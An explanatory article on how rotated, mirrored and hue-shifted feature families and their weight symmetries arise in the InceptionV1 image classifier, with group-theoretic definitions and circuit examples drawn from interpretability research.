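# Naturally occurring equivariance, branch specialization and weight banding in convolutional networks

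## Convolutional networks, features and circuits

A convolutional neural network is an image-processing program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose how the layers fit together, and training sets the weights. During training, the network classifies labelled photographs, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the errors. Nobody specifies what the individual parts should detect, but researchers at OpenAI who examined one such network in 2020 and 2021 found large-scale regularities. Many detectors were rotated or mirrored copies of one another, parallel pathways had come to contain different kinds of detectors, and the weights of the last layers had horizontal stripes.

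### What a convolutional layer computes

An image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Every layer turns a stack of grids into a new stack. A channel is one filter of a layer together with the grid of values, or activation map, that the filter produces over the image; "unit" and "neuron" are other words for the same thing. To get one value of output channel j, the layer takes a small window of the input, multiplies each number in it by a weight, and sums:

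out_j(x, y) = b_j + Σ_k Σ_u Σ_v W(u, v, k, j) · in_k(s·x + u, s·y + v)

Here k runs over the input channels, u and v run over the positions in the window, and b_j is a constant called the bias. The kernel is the window of weights, typically 3×3 or 5×5 positions. (The documentation of PyTorch's *Conv2d*, a standard software implementation, gives the same sum and calls the operation a cross-correlation, which is the stricter mathematical name.)

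The stride S is the number of positions the window moves between one output and the next. Padding is a border, usually of zeros, that lets the window reach the edges of the image. The online notes *Convolutional Networks* give the usual formula, in which an input of width I, a kernel of width K, padding P and stride S produce an output of width (I + 2P − K)/S + 1, rounded down. For example, a 224-pixel-wide image with a 7×7 kernel, padding 3 and stride 2 gives an output 112 positions wide.

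The formula uses the same weights at every position. A pattern that activates a channel in the upper left of the image will activate it just as much in the lower right, so the network does not need a separate detector for each place. The architecture does not do the same for rotation. Weights that respond to a vertical edge do not generally respond to a horizontal one, so a network that needs to detect both must learn separate weights for each.

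*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the weights between two convolutional layers as a four-dimensional array, indexed by relative horizontal position, relative vertical position, input channel and output channel. Fixing the two channels leaves a small two-dimensional array that can be shown as a picture. A positive weight means that activity in the input channel at that relative position excites the output channel, and a negative weight means that it inhibits the output channel. Much of the evidence for the three regularities consists of pictures like this.

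A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation. Pooling layers shrink the grids. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, and with a stride of 2 it halves the width and height.

Many networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel's final map with its average. A fully connected layer then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those averages, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging discards position, so a channel active only along the top of the map yields the same number as one equally active only along the bottom. A fully connected layer attached directly to 7×7 maps could treat the 49 positions differently, but it would need 49 times as many weights.

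### InceptionV1

Most of the early evidence comes from one network, GoogLeNet, which later work mostly calls InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014), and it won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge (*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*). ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the challenge version has 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds.

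The network begins with three ordinary convolutions, conv2d0 to conv2d2. Nine blocks follow, mixed3a to mixed5b, each with four parallel branches. The digit in a block's name changes whenever a pooling layer halves the grid, and the letter gives the block's order among those at that size. Szegedy and colleagues published the figures below.

| Layer | Output grid | Channels | Channels by branch (1×1, 3×3, 5×5, pooling) |
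|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 (7×7, stride 2) | 112×112 | 64 | no branches |
| conv2d1 (1×1) | 56×56 | 64 | no branches |
| conv2d2 (3×3) | 56×56 | 192 | no branches |
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 | 64, 128, 32, 32 |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 | 128, 192, 96, 64 |
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 512 | 192, 208, 48, 64 |
| mixed4b | 14×14 | 512 | 160, 224, 64, 64 |
| mixed4c | 14×14 | 512 | 128, 256, 64, 64 |
| mixed4d | 14×14 | 528 | 112, 288, 64, 64 |
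| mixed4e | 14×14 | 832 | 256, 320, 128, 128 |
| mixed5a | 7×7 | 832 | 256, 320, 128, 128 |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 1,024 | 384, 384, 128, 128 |

Global average pooling then reduces each of the 1,024 maps of mixed5b to one number, and one fully connected layer converts these numbers into scores for the 1,000 classes. Szegedy and colleagues found that replacing fully connected layers with average pooling raised accuracy by about 0.6%.

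*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) defines a branch as a sequence of layers that temporarily has no access to information processed in parallel elsewhere. An Inception block has four branches, and each receives the full output of the previous layer. The first applies a 1×1 convolution, which mixes channels at a single position. The second and third use a 1×1 convolution to reduce the number of channels, then apply a 3×3 and a 5×5 convolution respectively. The fourth takes the maximum over a 3×3 window, then applies a 1×1 convolution. The block concatenates the four results into one set of channels, so the branches stay separate only inside the block. A branch's name combines the name of its block with its kernel size, so mixed3b_5x5 refers to the 96 channels that the 5×5 branch contributes to mixed3b.

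The reduction step saves computation. The 5×5 branch of mixed3b first reduces 256 input channels to 32, and its two convolutions together have about 85,000 weights, whereas a 5×5 convolution directly from 256 channels to 96 would have about 614,000. The reduced layer makes the weights harder to study, because many unrelated signals share its few channels. *Visualizing Weights* therefore recommends multiplying the two sets of weights together and treating the product, called expanded weights, as one connection.

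Multiplying weights across layers ignores the ReLU in between, and it can mislead over longer stretches of the network. One unit in mixed3b responds to boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. It draws on detectors for both arrangements. Fine texture excites each of these detectors in one place and inhibits it in another. When Voss, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied the weights through to the layer before those detectors, the two effects cancelled and fine texture seemed to have no influence.

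Szegedy and colleagues used branches with different kernel sizes because they expected some groups of correlated units to sit close together in the image and others to spread over wider areas. They chose 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 kernels mostly for convenience, and thought it still questionable whether the network's success came from the principles behind its design. The design does not assign particular features, such as curves or colours, to particular branches.

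The layer names are easy to confuse because a widely used reimplementation shifts them by one letter. In TensorFlow's TF-Slim code (2016), the nine blocks run from Mixed_3b to Mixed_5c, so its Mixed_3b is the block that the table calls mixed3a, and its Mixed_5b is the second-to-last block. The channel count usually identifies the block, since mixed3b has 480 channels and Mixed_3b has 256. The same code uses 3×3 kernels where the original has 5×5. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) label the final block mixed_5b in one figure and mixed_5c in another.

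### Features, circuits and superposition

The research that identified the three regularities started from a claim about individual features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that networks are built of features and that people can understand them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. Sometimes a single channel represents a feature, and sometimes a weighted combination of channels does. Olah and colleagues call such a combination a direction, because the activations of a layer's channels form a vector and the weights define a direction in that vector space.

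Feature visualization is one of the two main methods for finding out what a channel responds to. It starts from an image of noise and adjusts the pixels until the channel's activation is as high as possible. Everything in the resulting picture is there because it raised the activation, so the method establishes a causal link, but only for images that activate the channel very strongly.

Dataset examples are real images, sorted by how strongly they activate the channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point out in *Feature Visualization* that these examples cover the whole range of activation, whereas optimization generally gives a single very strong example. Looking only at the top few images, however, can make the channel's meaning seem neater than the rest would support. To guard against this, Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, divided the range from zero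 to the maximum activation into ten equal intervals and drew images at random from each.

A circuit is a set of features in successive layers, together with the weights that connect them. For example, a car detector in mixed4c has positive weights for window detectors at the top of its kernel and for wheel detectors at the bottom, so it is most active when windows appear above wheels. Olah and colleagues argued that such accounts are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

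The next layer, however, contains no pure car detector. It spreads the car feature over several channels that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has channels by using overlapping combinations of channels. A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can separate the two signals, and the network needs fewer channels.

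Weights are harder to interpret when a channel takes part in several features. Such a channel looks polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. For example, one channel in mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected channels have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. This badly limited the original work on InceptionV1, as the researchers acknowledged at the time.

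Sparse autoencoders are the main later response. Such a model learns to rewrite an activation vector x, the values of all the channels at one position in the image, as a sum of a few directions:

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

The directions d_i are the same for all inputs, and f_i(x) measures how strongly each is present. Training penalizes a large sum of f_i(x), which keeps most of them at zero for any given input. The model has more directions than input channels. Gorton trained it on only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and only the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, with eight times as many directions as channels in each case.

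Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the first five layers of InceptionV1. One unit, which responds to boundaries and prefers fur on one side, seemed to split into a general boundary feature and a separate feature for fur boundaries at the same angle. Gorton called the work a very early report and offered examples rather than a systematic comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists known defects of the method, including duplicated features and features that change when training starts from a different random seed. A feature that a sparse autoencoder finds is better evidence than a glance at a polysemantic channel, but it is still the output of a fitted model.

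### Structures larger than a circuit

*Zoom In* was the first of nine articles in the Circuits thread, which the online machine learning journal Distill published between March 2020 and April 2021. Distill described the articles as early-stage exploratory research. Barez and colleagues count this research programme among the foundations of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks through their internal workings. The field has since expanded to language models.

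The approach was inherently slow because the circuits studied often had fewer than a dozen features, while InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons and roughly seven million weights. The researchers looked mainly at the largest weights, and *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that nobody knew how much the many small ones mattered. Even a complete catalogue of small circuits might not explain how the whole network fits together.

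Voss, Goh and colleagues compared work on circuits to tracing tiny veins. The most useful ideas in anatomy concern organs and organ systems, and they wondered whether a network had anything comparable. Petrov and colleagues also named the small scale of circuits as one of the approach's major limitations, and hoped that larger structures would help supply a higher-level account. They also had a practical interest, because a pattern that spans a whole layer may result from an architectural decision, which an engineer can change before retraining the network.

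Both articles call a regularity of this size a structural phenomenon, and they name the same three. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had already grouped these three together.

- Equivariance, in the sense of these articles, is the presence of many transformed copies of one feature, joined by weights that transform in the same way.
- Branch specialization is the clustering of features of one type in one branch, without any instruction to do so.
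- Weight banding is the appearance of horizontal stripes in the spatial weights of the last convolutional layers, in networks that end with global average pooling.

Equivariance, branch specialization and weight banding are the structural phenomena the group happened to notice, and nobody presented them as a complete list. They also differ somewhat in kind. Olah and colleagues class equivariance as a circuit motif too, meaning a pattern that recurs in many small circuits. They count it as structural because a given type of equivariance is often widespread in some layers and rare in others. Weight banding has no such small-scale version. Petrov and colleagues stress that no individual weight in a banded layer is unusual and only the uniformity across the layer stands out.

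## Families of transformed copies of a feature

Ten channels in mixed3b respond to curves, each to curves at a different angle. Calling these channels copies of a single feature means that rotating the image has the same effect as swapping the channels around. Group theory makes that statement exact and helps separate true families from sets of features that merely resemble one.

### Groups, equivariance and invariance

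A group is a set of transformations that people can combine and undo. Combining two members g and h gives a third member, written gh. *Approximately Equivariant Neural Processes* (2024) lists the three conditions that the combination must meet:

- Grouping does not matter, so (gh)k = g(hk).
- One member, the identity e, changes nothing, so eg = ge = g.
- Every member g has an inverse g⁻¹ that undoes it, so gg⁻¹ = e.

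Rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group. For example, two rotations by 270° make 540°, which has the same effect as 180°. Rotations by 0° and 90° alone do not form a group, because two rotations by 90° make 180°, which is not in the set.

A group action specifies how each member of a group transforms the objects in some space. The identity must leave every object unchanged, and applying h and then g must have the same effect as applying gh. One group can act on several spaces. For example, the same rotation can move the pixels of an image and reorder a list of activations.

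A function f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every g in the group and every input x. On the left, g acts on the input, and on the right it acts on the output. Invariance, f(g·x) = f(x), is the special case in which every g acts on the output as the identity, as Cohen and Welling (2016) point out in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*.

The definition would exclude almost nothing if g could act on the output in any way. For a network that gives a different output for every input, one could define g·f(x) as f(g·x). Cohen and Welling require a linear action, which means that each g has one matrix that is the same for every input. The condition for the families in InceptionV1 is stricter, because g may only reorder the channels.

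Invariance discards information that later layers may need. Without the orientation of an eye or a snout, for example, a later layer cannot detect whether the parts of a face fit together. Cohen and Welling tested the effect of invariance on randomly rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary network had an error rate of 5.03%, while a network with group convolutions, layers designed to share weights across rotations, had an error rate of 2.28%. When they made the features invariant to rotation after every layer, the error rate rose to 3.21%.

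### Translation in a convolutional layer

The simplest example of equivariance in a convolutional network is translation. Take one input channel and one output channel, with a stride of 1, and leave out the bias:

out(x, y) = Σ_u Σ_v W(u, v) · in(x + u, y + v)

Now shift the image by a positions horizontally and c vertically, so that the new input at (x, y) is in(x − a, y − c). The layer computes

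Σ_u Σ_v W(u, v) · in(x − a + u, y − c + v) = out(x − a, y − c)

which is the old output, shifted by the same amount. The ReLU treats each number separately, so it preserves the property.

Real networks are only approximately equivariant to translation. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (2024) attributes the discrepancy to the finite size of the input, because a pattern near the border meets padding or leaves the frame. Stride is another cause. Cohen and Welling note that after a layer with stride 2, equivariance holds only for a smaller group of shifts. By mixed3b, InceptionV1 reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a map 28 positions wide, so shifting the image by 8 pixels moves the map by one position, while a shift of 3 pixels has no exact counterpart.

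Cohen and Welling show that filtering a rotated image gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter rotated the opposite way, and then rotating the output map. A single channel is therefore not equivariant to rotation, because its filter is fixed. If the network has also learned the rotated filter, another channel contains the required output, and the stack of maps as a whole is equivariant.

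### Ten rotated curve detectors

Olah and colleagues apply the definition to the ten curve detectors with the group Z₁₀, the integers from 0 to 9 under addition modulo 10. The integer k stands for a rotation by k × 36°. At a given position in the image, the ten detectors produce a list of activations:

f(x) = (curve₁(x), curve₂(x), …, curve₁₀(x))

Rotating the image about that position by 36° should move every entry one place along the list, with the tenth moving to the first. The table shows this with made-up activations for a curve that best fits the third detector.

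| Rotation of the image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 36° | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 252° | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 288° | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A rotation by 288° is eight steps, so the 9 moves from place 3, past the end of the list, and back around to place 1. Rotating by 36° and then by 252° gives the same list, as the definition of a group action requires.

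Each rotation corresponds to a 10×10 matrix with a single 1 in every row and column, so it reorders the activations without changing their values. The largest activation is always 9 and the sum is always 14. A later unit that added all ten activations with equal weights would therefore be invariant to these rotations.

If the image turns about some other point, the activations also move to a new place in the map. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, give the general rule, which for a rotation g about the origin is

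F(p) → ρ(g) · F(g⁻¹p)

Here F(p) is the list of activations at position p, and ρ(g) is the matrix that reorders it. The new list at p is the old list from the position that the rotation moves to p, with its entries shifted.

Z₁₀ is an idealization of the real family. A 36° rotation does not map a square grid of pixels onto itself, so software has to interpolate. The detectors are also unevenly spaced. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found two large gaps and some smaller ones in the angles that the ten units cover.

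### The kinds of family in InceptionV1

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues define a family as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. Their 2020 article on equivariance lists the families in InceptionV1 by the transformation that relates their members.

| Transformation | Examples | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, repeating after 360° | Curves, high-low frequency boundaries | Early layers |
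| Rotation, repeating after 180° | Lines | Early layers |
| Rotation, repeating after 90° | Hatch textures | Early layers |
| Scale | Circles | Small copies in early layers, large ones later |
| Hue | Colour centre-surround | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Hue and rotation together | Colour contrast | Early layers |
| Horizontal reflection | Dog snouts, S-curves, a human beside an animal | Middle layers |

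High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, as when a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) identifies fifteen of them in mixed3a. Rotating a detector by 180° swaps its fine and coarse sides, so the family has to cover all 360°. Many boundary detectors in the next layer respond regardless of which side has the fine detail.

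A line looks the same after a half turn, so a family of line detectors repeats after 180°. Hatch textures, with strokes crossing at right angles, repeat after 90°. In general, if k of n evenly spaced rotations leave a feature unchanged, the feature needs only n/k channels. *Equivariant Transporter Network* (2022) describes the effect of rotation as a cyclic shift of those channels, modulo n/k. With rotations in steps of 30°, n is 12, so curves would need twelve channels, lines six and hatch textures three. Turning a line by 180° shifts its six activations by six places, which returns each one to where it started.

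Mixed3b also has rotated families of detectors for boundaries, for divots (sharp curves that stick out), and for fur parting in a particular direction. Rotated copies become less prominent in the middle layers, where mirrored pairs are common. Weiler and Cesa similarly observe that edges and other small features in photographs occur at any angle, while the scene as a whole usually has a clear upright direction.

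Mirrored pairs involve a group with only two members, the identity and the flip, and flipping twice restores the original. Reflection is a separate case from rotation. An S-curve looks the same after a half turn, but no rotation turns it into its mirror image, so a network that detects both shapes needs two features. *Zoom In* describes a larger example in InceptionV1, which keeps separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads over three layers and then combines them in units that respond to both.

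Members of a hue family differ in colour rather than position. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, so shifts of hue combine as rotations do. A colour centre-surround unit responds to one hue in the middle of its window and the opposite hue around it, and other units do the same for other pairs of hues. Olah and colleagues found such units as late as the seventh or eighth layer (mixed4b or mixed4c).

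Colour contrast units respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so they vary in both hue and orientation. The two are not independent. Take a unit that responds to hue 30° on the left and hue 210° on the right. Shifting both hues by 180° swaps the colours, and so does rotating the unit by 180°:

(hue + 180°, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180°)

Rotating the unit by 180° and also shifting its hues by 180° leaves it unchanged. With orientation and hue each varied in steps of 30°, there are 12 × 12 = 144 combinations but only 72 different features. Olah and colleagues therefore arrange the family in a chart that covers 360° of orientation and only 180° of hue. The bottom of the chart continues at the top, with the orientation shifted by 180°.

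Scaled copies of a feature fit the idea of a family less well. InceptionV1 has detectors for small circles in mixed3a and for large ones in mixed4a. Copies at different sizes usually lie in different layers, so they fall outside the *Zoom In* definition of a family, which applies to a single layer. They also do not form a complete set under the group of enlargements and reductions. If doubling the image moves activity from the small-circle unit to the large-circle unit, doubling it again should move the activity to a unit for still larger circles, and at some point the network has no such unit. The group equation can therefore hold over part of the range of sizes, but not for every enlargement.

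### Cases that strain the definition

Some rotated families are missing a member, a gap that Olah and colleagues call a hole. Suppose the fourth detector in the worked example did not exist. Before the rotation, the remaining nine detectors would include activations of 2 and 9. After a rotation by 36°, the 9 would belong to the missing detector, leaving only activations of 2 and 3. Reordering the first list cannot produce the second, so the family fails the exact definition at that angle even though the other members behave as expected.

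The curve detectors have gaps of this kind. Cammarata and colleagues found that other units in the layer, which respond to curves at two quite different angles, help fill them. Gorton later found further curve detectors in the gaps by looking at combinations of channels.

Olah and colleagues also include pairs of features that differ in what they depict. For example, some units respond to dogs with short snouts and others to the same kind of head with a long snout. Swapping the labels "short" and "long" generates a two-element group, but the group's action on images is difficult to define. No fixed operation on pixels lengthens a snout in every photograph, including photographs without a dog, and lengthening a long snout does not make it short.

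Units that detect the same feature in humans and in dogs have a similar problem. Many different dogs could correspond to one human, so there is no definite, reversible way to transform one image into the other. The two units that detect a human beside an animal do not have this problem. One detects the human on the left and the other detects the human on the right, so mirroring the image turns one case into the other.

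The camera perspective example comes from a network trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. Camera movements form a group because they can be combined and reversed. But one photograph does not generally determine what the camera would record from another position, because surfaces hidden in the first view may appear in the second. The group acts on the three-dimensional scene but has no general action on the flat image.

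Olah and colleagues consider these last cases essentially the same phenomenon as equivariance, though they acknowledge that people would not classically call them that. Grouping them together is reasonable when the aim is to make a network easier to study, since understanding the long-snout unit helps a researcher understand the short-snout one. It is too loose as a mathematical claim, because the snout, human-dog and perspective families only resemble the complete families related by rotation, hue or reflection, which can satisfy the group definition at least approximately.

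Equivariance can also occur without any family of copies. Weiler and Cesa give the example of an image gradient, which records the direction and strength of the change in brightness at each point using two numbers, one horizontal and one vertical. If the gradient is (1, 0), rotating the image by 36° changes it to about (0.81, 0.59). The new values are weighted sums of the old ones, given by a rotation matrix that is the same for every input. Two channels can therefore be equivariant to rotation by any angle, while a family that only reorders its channels would need a separate channel for each step of rotation.

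### Testing the copies with rotated stimuli

Units whose feature visualizations look like rotated copies of one another may still respond differently to ordinary images. Olah and colleagues describe a more direct test. They take photographs that strongly excite one curve detector, rotate them, and record the responses of the whole family. As the photographs rotate, the first unit's activation gradually falls and the detector for the next orientation becomes active. Over a full turn, each unit responds at its expected orientation.

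Cammarata and colleagues plot these responses as a joint tuning curve, with rotation angle on one axis and activation on the other. Each detector has a roughly bell-shaped peak around its preferred angle. The photographs keep the same content as they turn, so the units cannot just be responding to different objects that tend to have curves at different angles.

Photographs limit what an experimenter can vary, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew artificial curves. They varied the angle and radius separately, then tried different colours and filled shapes. Some simple drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The units responded to a wide range of radii, and colour made little difference. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports a similar experiment that varied the angle of the boundary and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit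 responded to a limited range of angles, and together they covered the full circle.

A family of features can be equivariant even if each member's response has a second peak at another orientation. For example, curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves rotated 180° from their preferred orientation. These weak responses, which Cammarata and colleagues call echoes, disappear by mixed3b. If every member of a family has the same echo, rotating the image still only reorders the activations.

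In the artificial curves, barely perceptible changes in angle or curvature could also alter a unit's activation by several standard deviations. Exact equivariance requires f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every image, but a tuning curve can have smooth peaks even when the two sides differ greatly for particular images. The evidence that the curve detectors are rotated versions of one feature is strong, but it supports only approximate equivariance.

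High-low frequency detectors provide some evidence from outside InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* identifies families that cover the full circle in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. These families all lie between 29% and 33% of the way through their networks. The article reports candidates for only three directions in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places. Olah and colleagues report finding at least some equivariance in every network they studied that was trained on natural images, but they do not give a count.

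### Finding families by hand

The catalogue depends on people noticing that units belong together, which Olah and colleagues describe as considerable work. They warn that one member of a family may have slightly different connections or respond to an exception that the others ignore. Someone who studies one unit and assumes the rest are exact copies would miss such differences. Close study is also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors, but they spent months.

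Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, proposed an automatic alternative. Their method searches for properties of the input, such as orientation, that account for much of the variation in a group of units' activations, without needing labels for those properties. It first correctly recovered the known properties of an artificial set of edge filters, and it also identified the properties that matter in the first two layers of InceptionV1. Those layers are among the easiest to study by hand, and the result does not extend to the mirrored dog heads and other families deeper in the network.

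## Circuits whose weights rotate or flip with the feature

A unit's response depends on its weights, so units that behave like rotated copies of one another should have weights that are rotated copies too. Olah and colleagues found many such sets of weights in InceptionV1, and they regard the units' behaviour as a reflection of a deeper symmetry in the weights. One equation describes this symmetry, and it extends the weight sharing that every convolutional layer already has.

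### From shared positions to shared rotations

Count every channel at every position as a separate neuron, and write W(a → b) for the weight from neuron a to neuron b. A convolutional layer uses the same kernel everywhere, so for every shift t

W((p, a) → (q, b)) = W((p + t, a) → (q + t, b))

where p and q are the positions of the two neurons, and a and b are now their channels. Only the offset between p and q affects the weight. Olah and colleagues replace the shift with a general transformation T:

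W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

Here T(a) is the neuron that detects the transformed version of whatever a detects. If a detects vertical lines and T is a rotation by 90°, T(a) detects horizontal lines. A convolutional layer enforces the equation for shifts. Nothing enforces it for rotations, reflections or changes of hue, but networks learn weights that approximately satisfy it, probably because small patterns occur at every angle in photographs.

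The equation follows from the definition of equivariance. Suppose a layer multiplies a list of activations x by a matrix W, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Let P be the matrix that reorders the inputs when the image rotates, and Q the matrix that reorders the outputs. Equivariance requires W(Px) = Q(Wx) for every x, so WP = QW, and therefore

W = Q W P⁻¹

This means that the weight from a to b equals the weight from T(a) to T(b). Conversely, any layer with such weights is equivariant if the members of each output family share one bias. The ReLU preserves equivariance, as it does for translation.

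A rotation also moves positions, so the kernel between two channels has to turn along with the features. Weiler and Cesa write this requirement as

k(gu) = ρ_out(g) · k(u) · ρ_in(g⁻¹)

where k(u) contains the weights between all pairs of channels at offset u, and the two ρ matrices describe how the rotation g acts on the channels of each layer. For families of copies, the kernel from T(a) to T(b) is simply the kernel from a to b, rotated.

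The ReLU restricts what ρ can be. For example, it would break the equivariance of the two-channel image gradient by setting negative values to zero. Bökman and Kahl (2023) point out in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* that if every layer of a ReLU network is equivariant, a transformation can only reorder the hidden channels and multiply them by positive constants. Families of copies are therefore the only form that equivariance can take in the hidden layers of such a network. The constants allow one copy to be twice as active as the others, for instance, if its outgoing weights are half as large.

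An equivariant network can have layers that are not equivariant. Bökman and Kahl give the example of a first layer that uses only one of two inputs, followed by a second layer that multiplies the result by zero. The output is always zero, so swapping the inputs doesn't change it, but the first layer treats them differently. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove that for a large class of equivariant networks, there is another choice of weights that computes the same function and makes every layer equivariant.

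### Oriented features from unoriented parts

Rotating an invariant feature gives the same feature, so T(a) = a. If the inputs are invariant and the outputs form a family, every member of the family uses the same inputs, and only the spatial arrangement of the weights rotates from one member to the next. Olah and colleagues call this an invariant→equivariant circuit.

The high-low frequency detectors of mixed3a are the best-documented case. Such a unit could get its orientation in at least two ways: by combining oriented parts, or by placing unoriented parts on different sides of its window. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* decided between these by examining the weights from conv2d2. Most of the strong inputs to a given detector fell into two clusters, one exciting it on the left and inhibiting it on the right, and the other doing the opposite. The same two clusters appeared for every detector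 in the family, with the pattern rotated to a different angle.

The researchers then used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights as a sum of a few simple patterns. For detector d, input channel c and offset u, the result has the form

W_d(u, c) ≈ A_d(u) · h_c + B_d(u) · l_c

The lists h and l record how much each input channel belongs to the two clusters, and they are the same for all detectors. Only the spatial maps A_d and B_d depend on the detector, and B_d is close to −A_d. On artificial textures, the combination of channels in h responded to fine detail and the combination in l to coarse detail, mostly regardless of the texture's angle, as the invariant→equivariant account requires.

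InceptionV1's architecture may have made the factors look unusually clean, because its 1×1 reduction already forces the weights through few channels. However, the researchers recovered similar factors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet, including in networks without that reduction. They also report an exception, unit 181 of conv2d2, which detects contrasts between textures. Because this unit already has a spatial structure, they expected it to excite one of the detectors in a stripe down the middle of the window, but its weights followed the pattern for fine detail.

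Olah and colleagues describe a similar circuit for colour. A general colour signal and a black-and-white signal combine into units that respond to colour on one side and black and white on the other, at various angles.

Reflections work the same way as rotations. Two mirrored units detect a human beside an animal. In each, human detectors excite the side where the human should be and inhibit the other side, while other units, mainly dog detectors, do the opposite. Flipping one unit's weights horizontally gives approximately the weights of the other.

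### Unoriented features from oriented parts

The roles of input and output are reversed in an equivariant→invariant circuit, where a whole family feeds one unit and T(b) = b. The unit needs a rotated kernel for each member of the family.

For example, units that detect a contrast between green and purple at different angles combine into detectors for a green centre surrounded by purple, and for the reverse. The weights rotate because each contrast unit is useful evidence at a different place around the centre, and that place turns with the unit's preferred contrast. At the right-hand edge of a green centre, green is on the left and purple on the right, while at the top edge purple is above green.

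Olah and colleagues describe these weights as the pattern of the high-low circuit transposed, meaning with inputs and outputs swapped. The matrix equation shows why this works in general. The inverse of a reordering matrix is its transpose, so transposing both sides of W = Q W P⁻¹ gives

Wᵀ = P Wᵀ Q⁻¹

This is the same condition with P and Q exchanged. For four orientations, an invariant→equivariant circuit has one kernel K and its three rotations in a column, because one input feeds four outputs, while an equivariant→invariant circuit has them in a row. Swapping input and output also reverses each offset, which rotates every kernel by 180°, but the four kernels are still rotations of one another. The two circuits have transposed patterns, but they connect different features and do not share weights.

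The arrangement of a unit's inputs determines which shape it detects. For example, two units take input from very early line detectors. One detects small circles because it takes lines perpendicular to the radius at each point around its centre. The other takes lines parallel to the radius, so it detects lines that spread out from a point.

Curve detectors also combine into detectors for circles and evolutes (the evolute of an ellipse is a four-pointed star with inward-curving sides). Curves in conv2d2 form a small circle in mixed3a, curves in mixed3a form a medium evolute in mixed3b, and curves in mixed3b form a large circle and a large evolute in mixed4a. Because the same pattern recurs at several sizes, the circuit shows scale equivariance as well as rotational equivariance.

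Sometimes a network creates a family and combines its members almost immediately. For example, the units that contrast colour with black and white feed into detectors for a coloured surround with a black-and-white centre, or the reverse. A kernel joining two invariant features directly must look the same after every rotation, so it can distinguish the centre from the surround but not left from right. Weiler and Cesa trained a network on rotated handwritten digits using only kernels that looked the same after every rotation and reflection, and its error rate was 5.21%. Keeping 16 rotations and their mirror images as separate channels until the end reduced this to 1.65%.

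The dog-head circuit shows that an intermediate oriented stage can preserve how the parts of a head are arranged. Olah and colleagues describe in *Zoom In* how the left-facing and right-facing pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the difference between them. Units for a head with a neck detect the head only on the correct side. The final units respond to a head facing either way, but left-facing and right-facing heads excite them in regions that extend in opposite directions from the centre, so that the snouts meet at the same point.

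Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". They were somewhat surprised that gradient descent found this more careful solution, since a network could have reached the same classification by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snouts. Some parts of heads also influence the final units directly.

### When both layers contain families

In an equivariant→equivariant circuit, both the inputs and the outputs change under the transformation. Suppose that each layer has n evenly spaced orientations, numbered from 0 to n − 1. Rotating both features by k steps must leave the weight unchanged apart from turning its kernel:

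W(aᵢ → bⱼ) = W(aᵢ₊ₖ → bⱼ₊ₖ)

The indices wrap around after n − 1. Choosing k = −i gives W(aᵢ → bⱼ) = W(a₀ → bⱼ₋ᵢ), so the weight depends only on j − i, the relative orientation of the two features.

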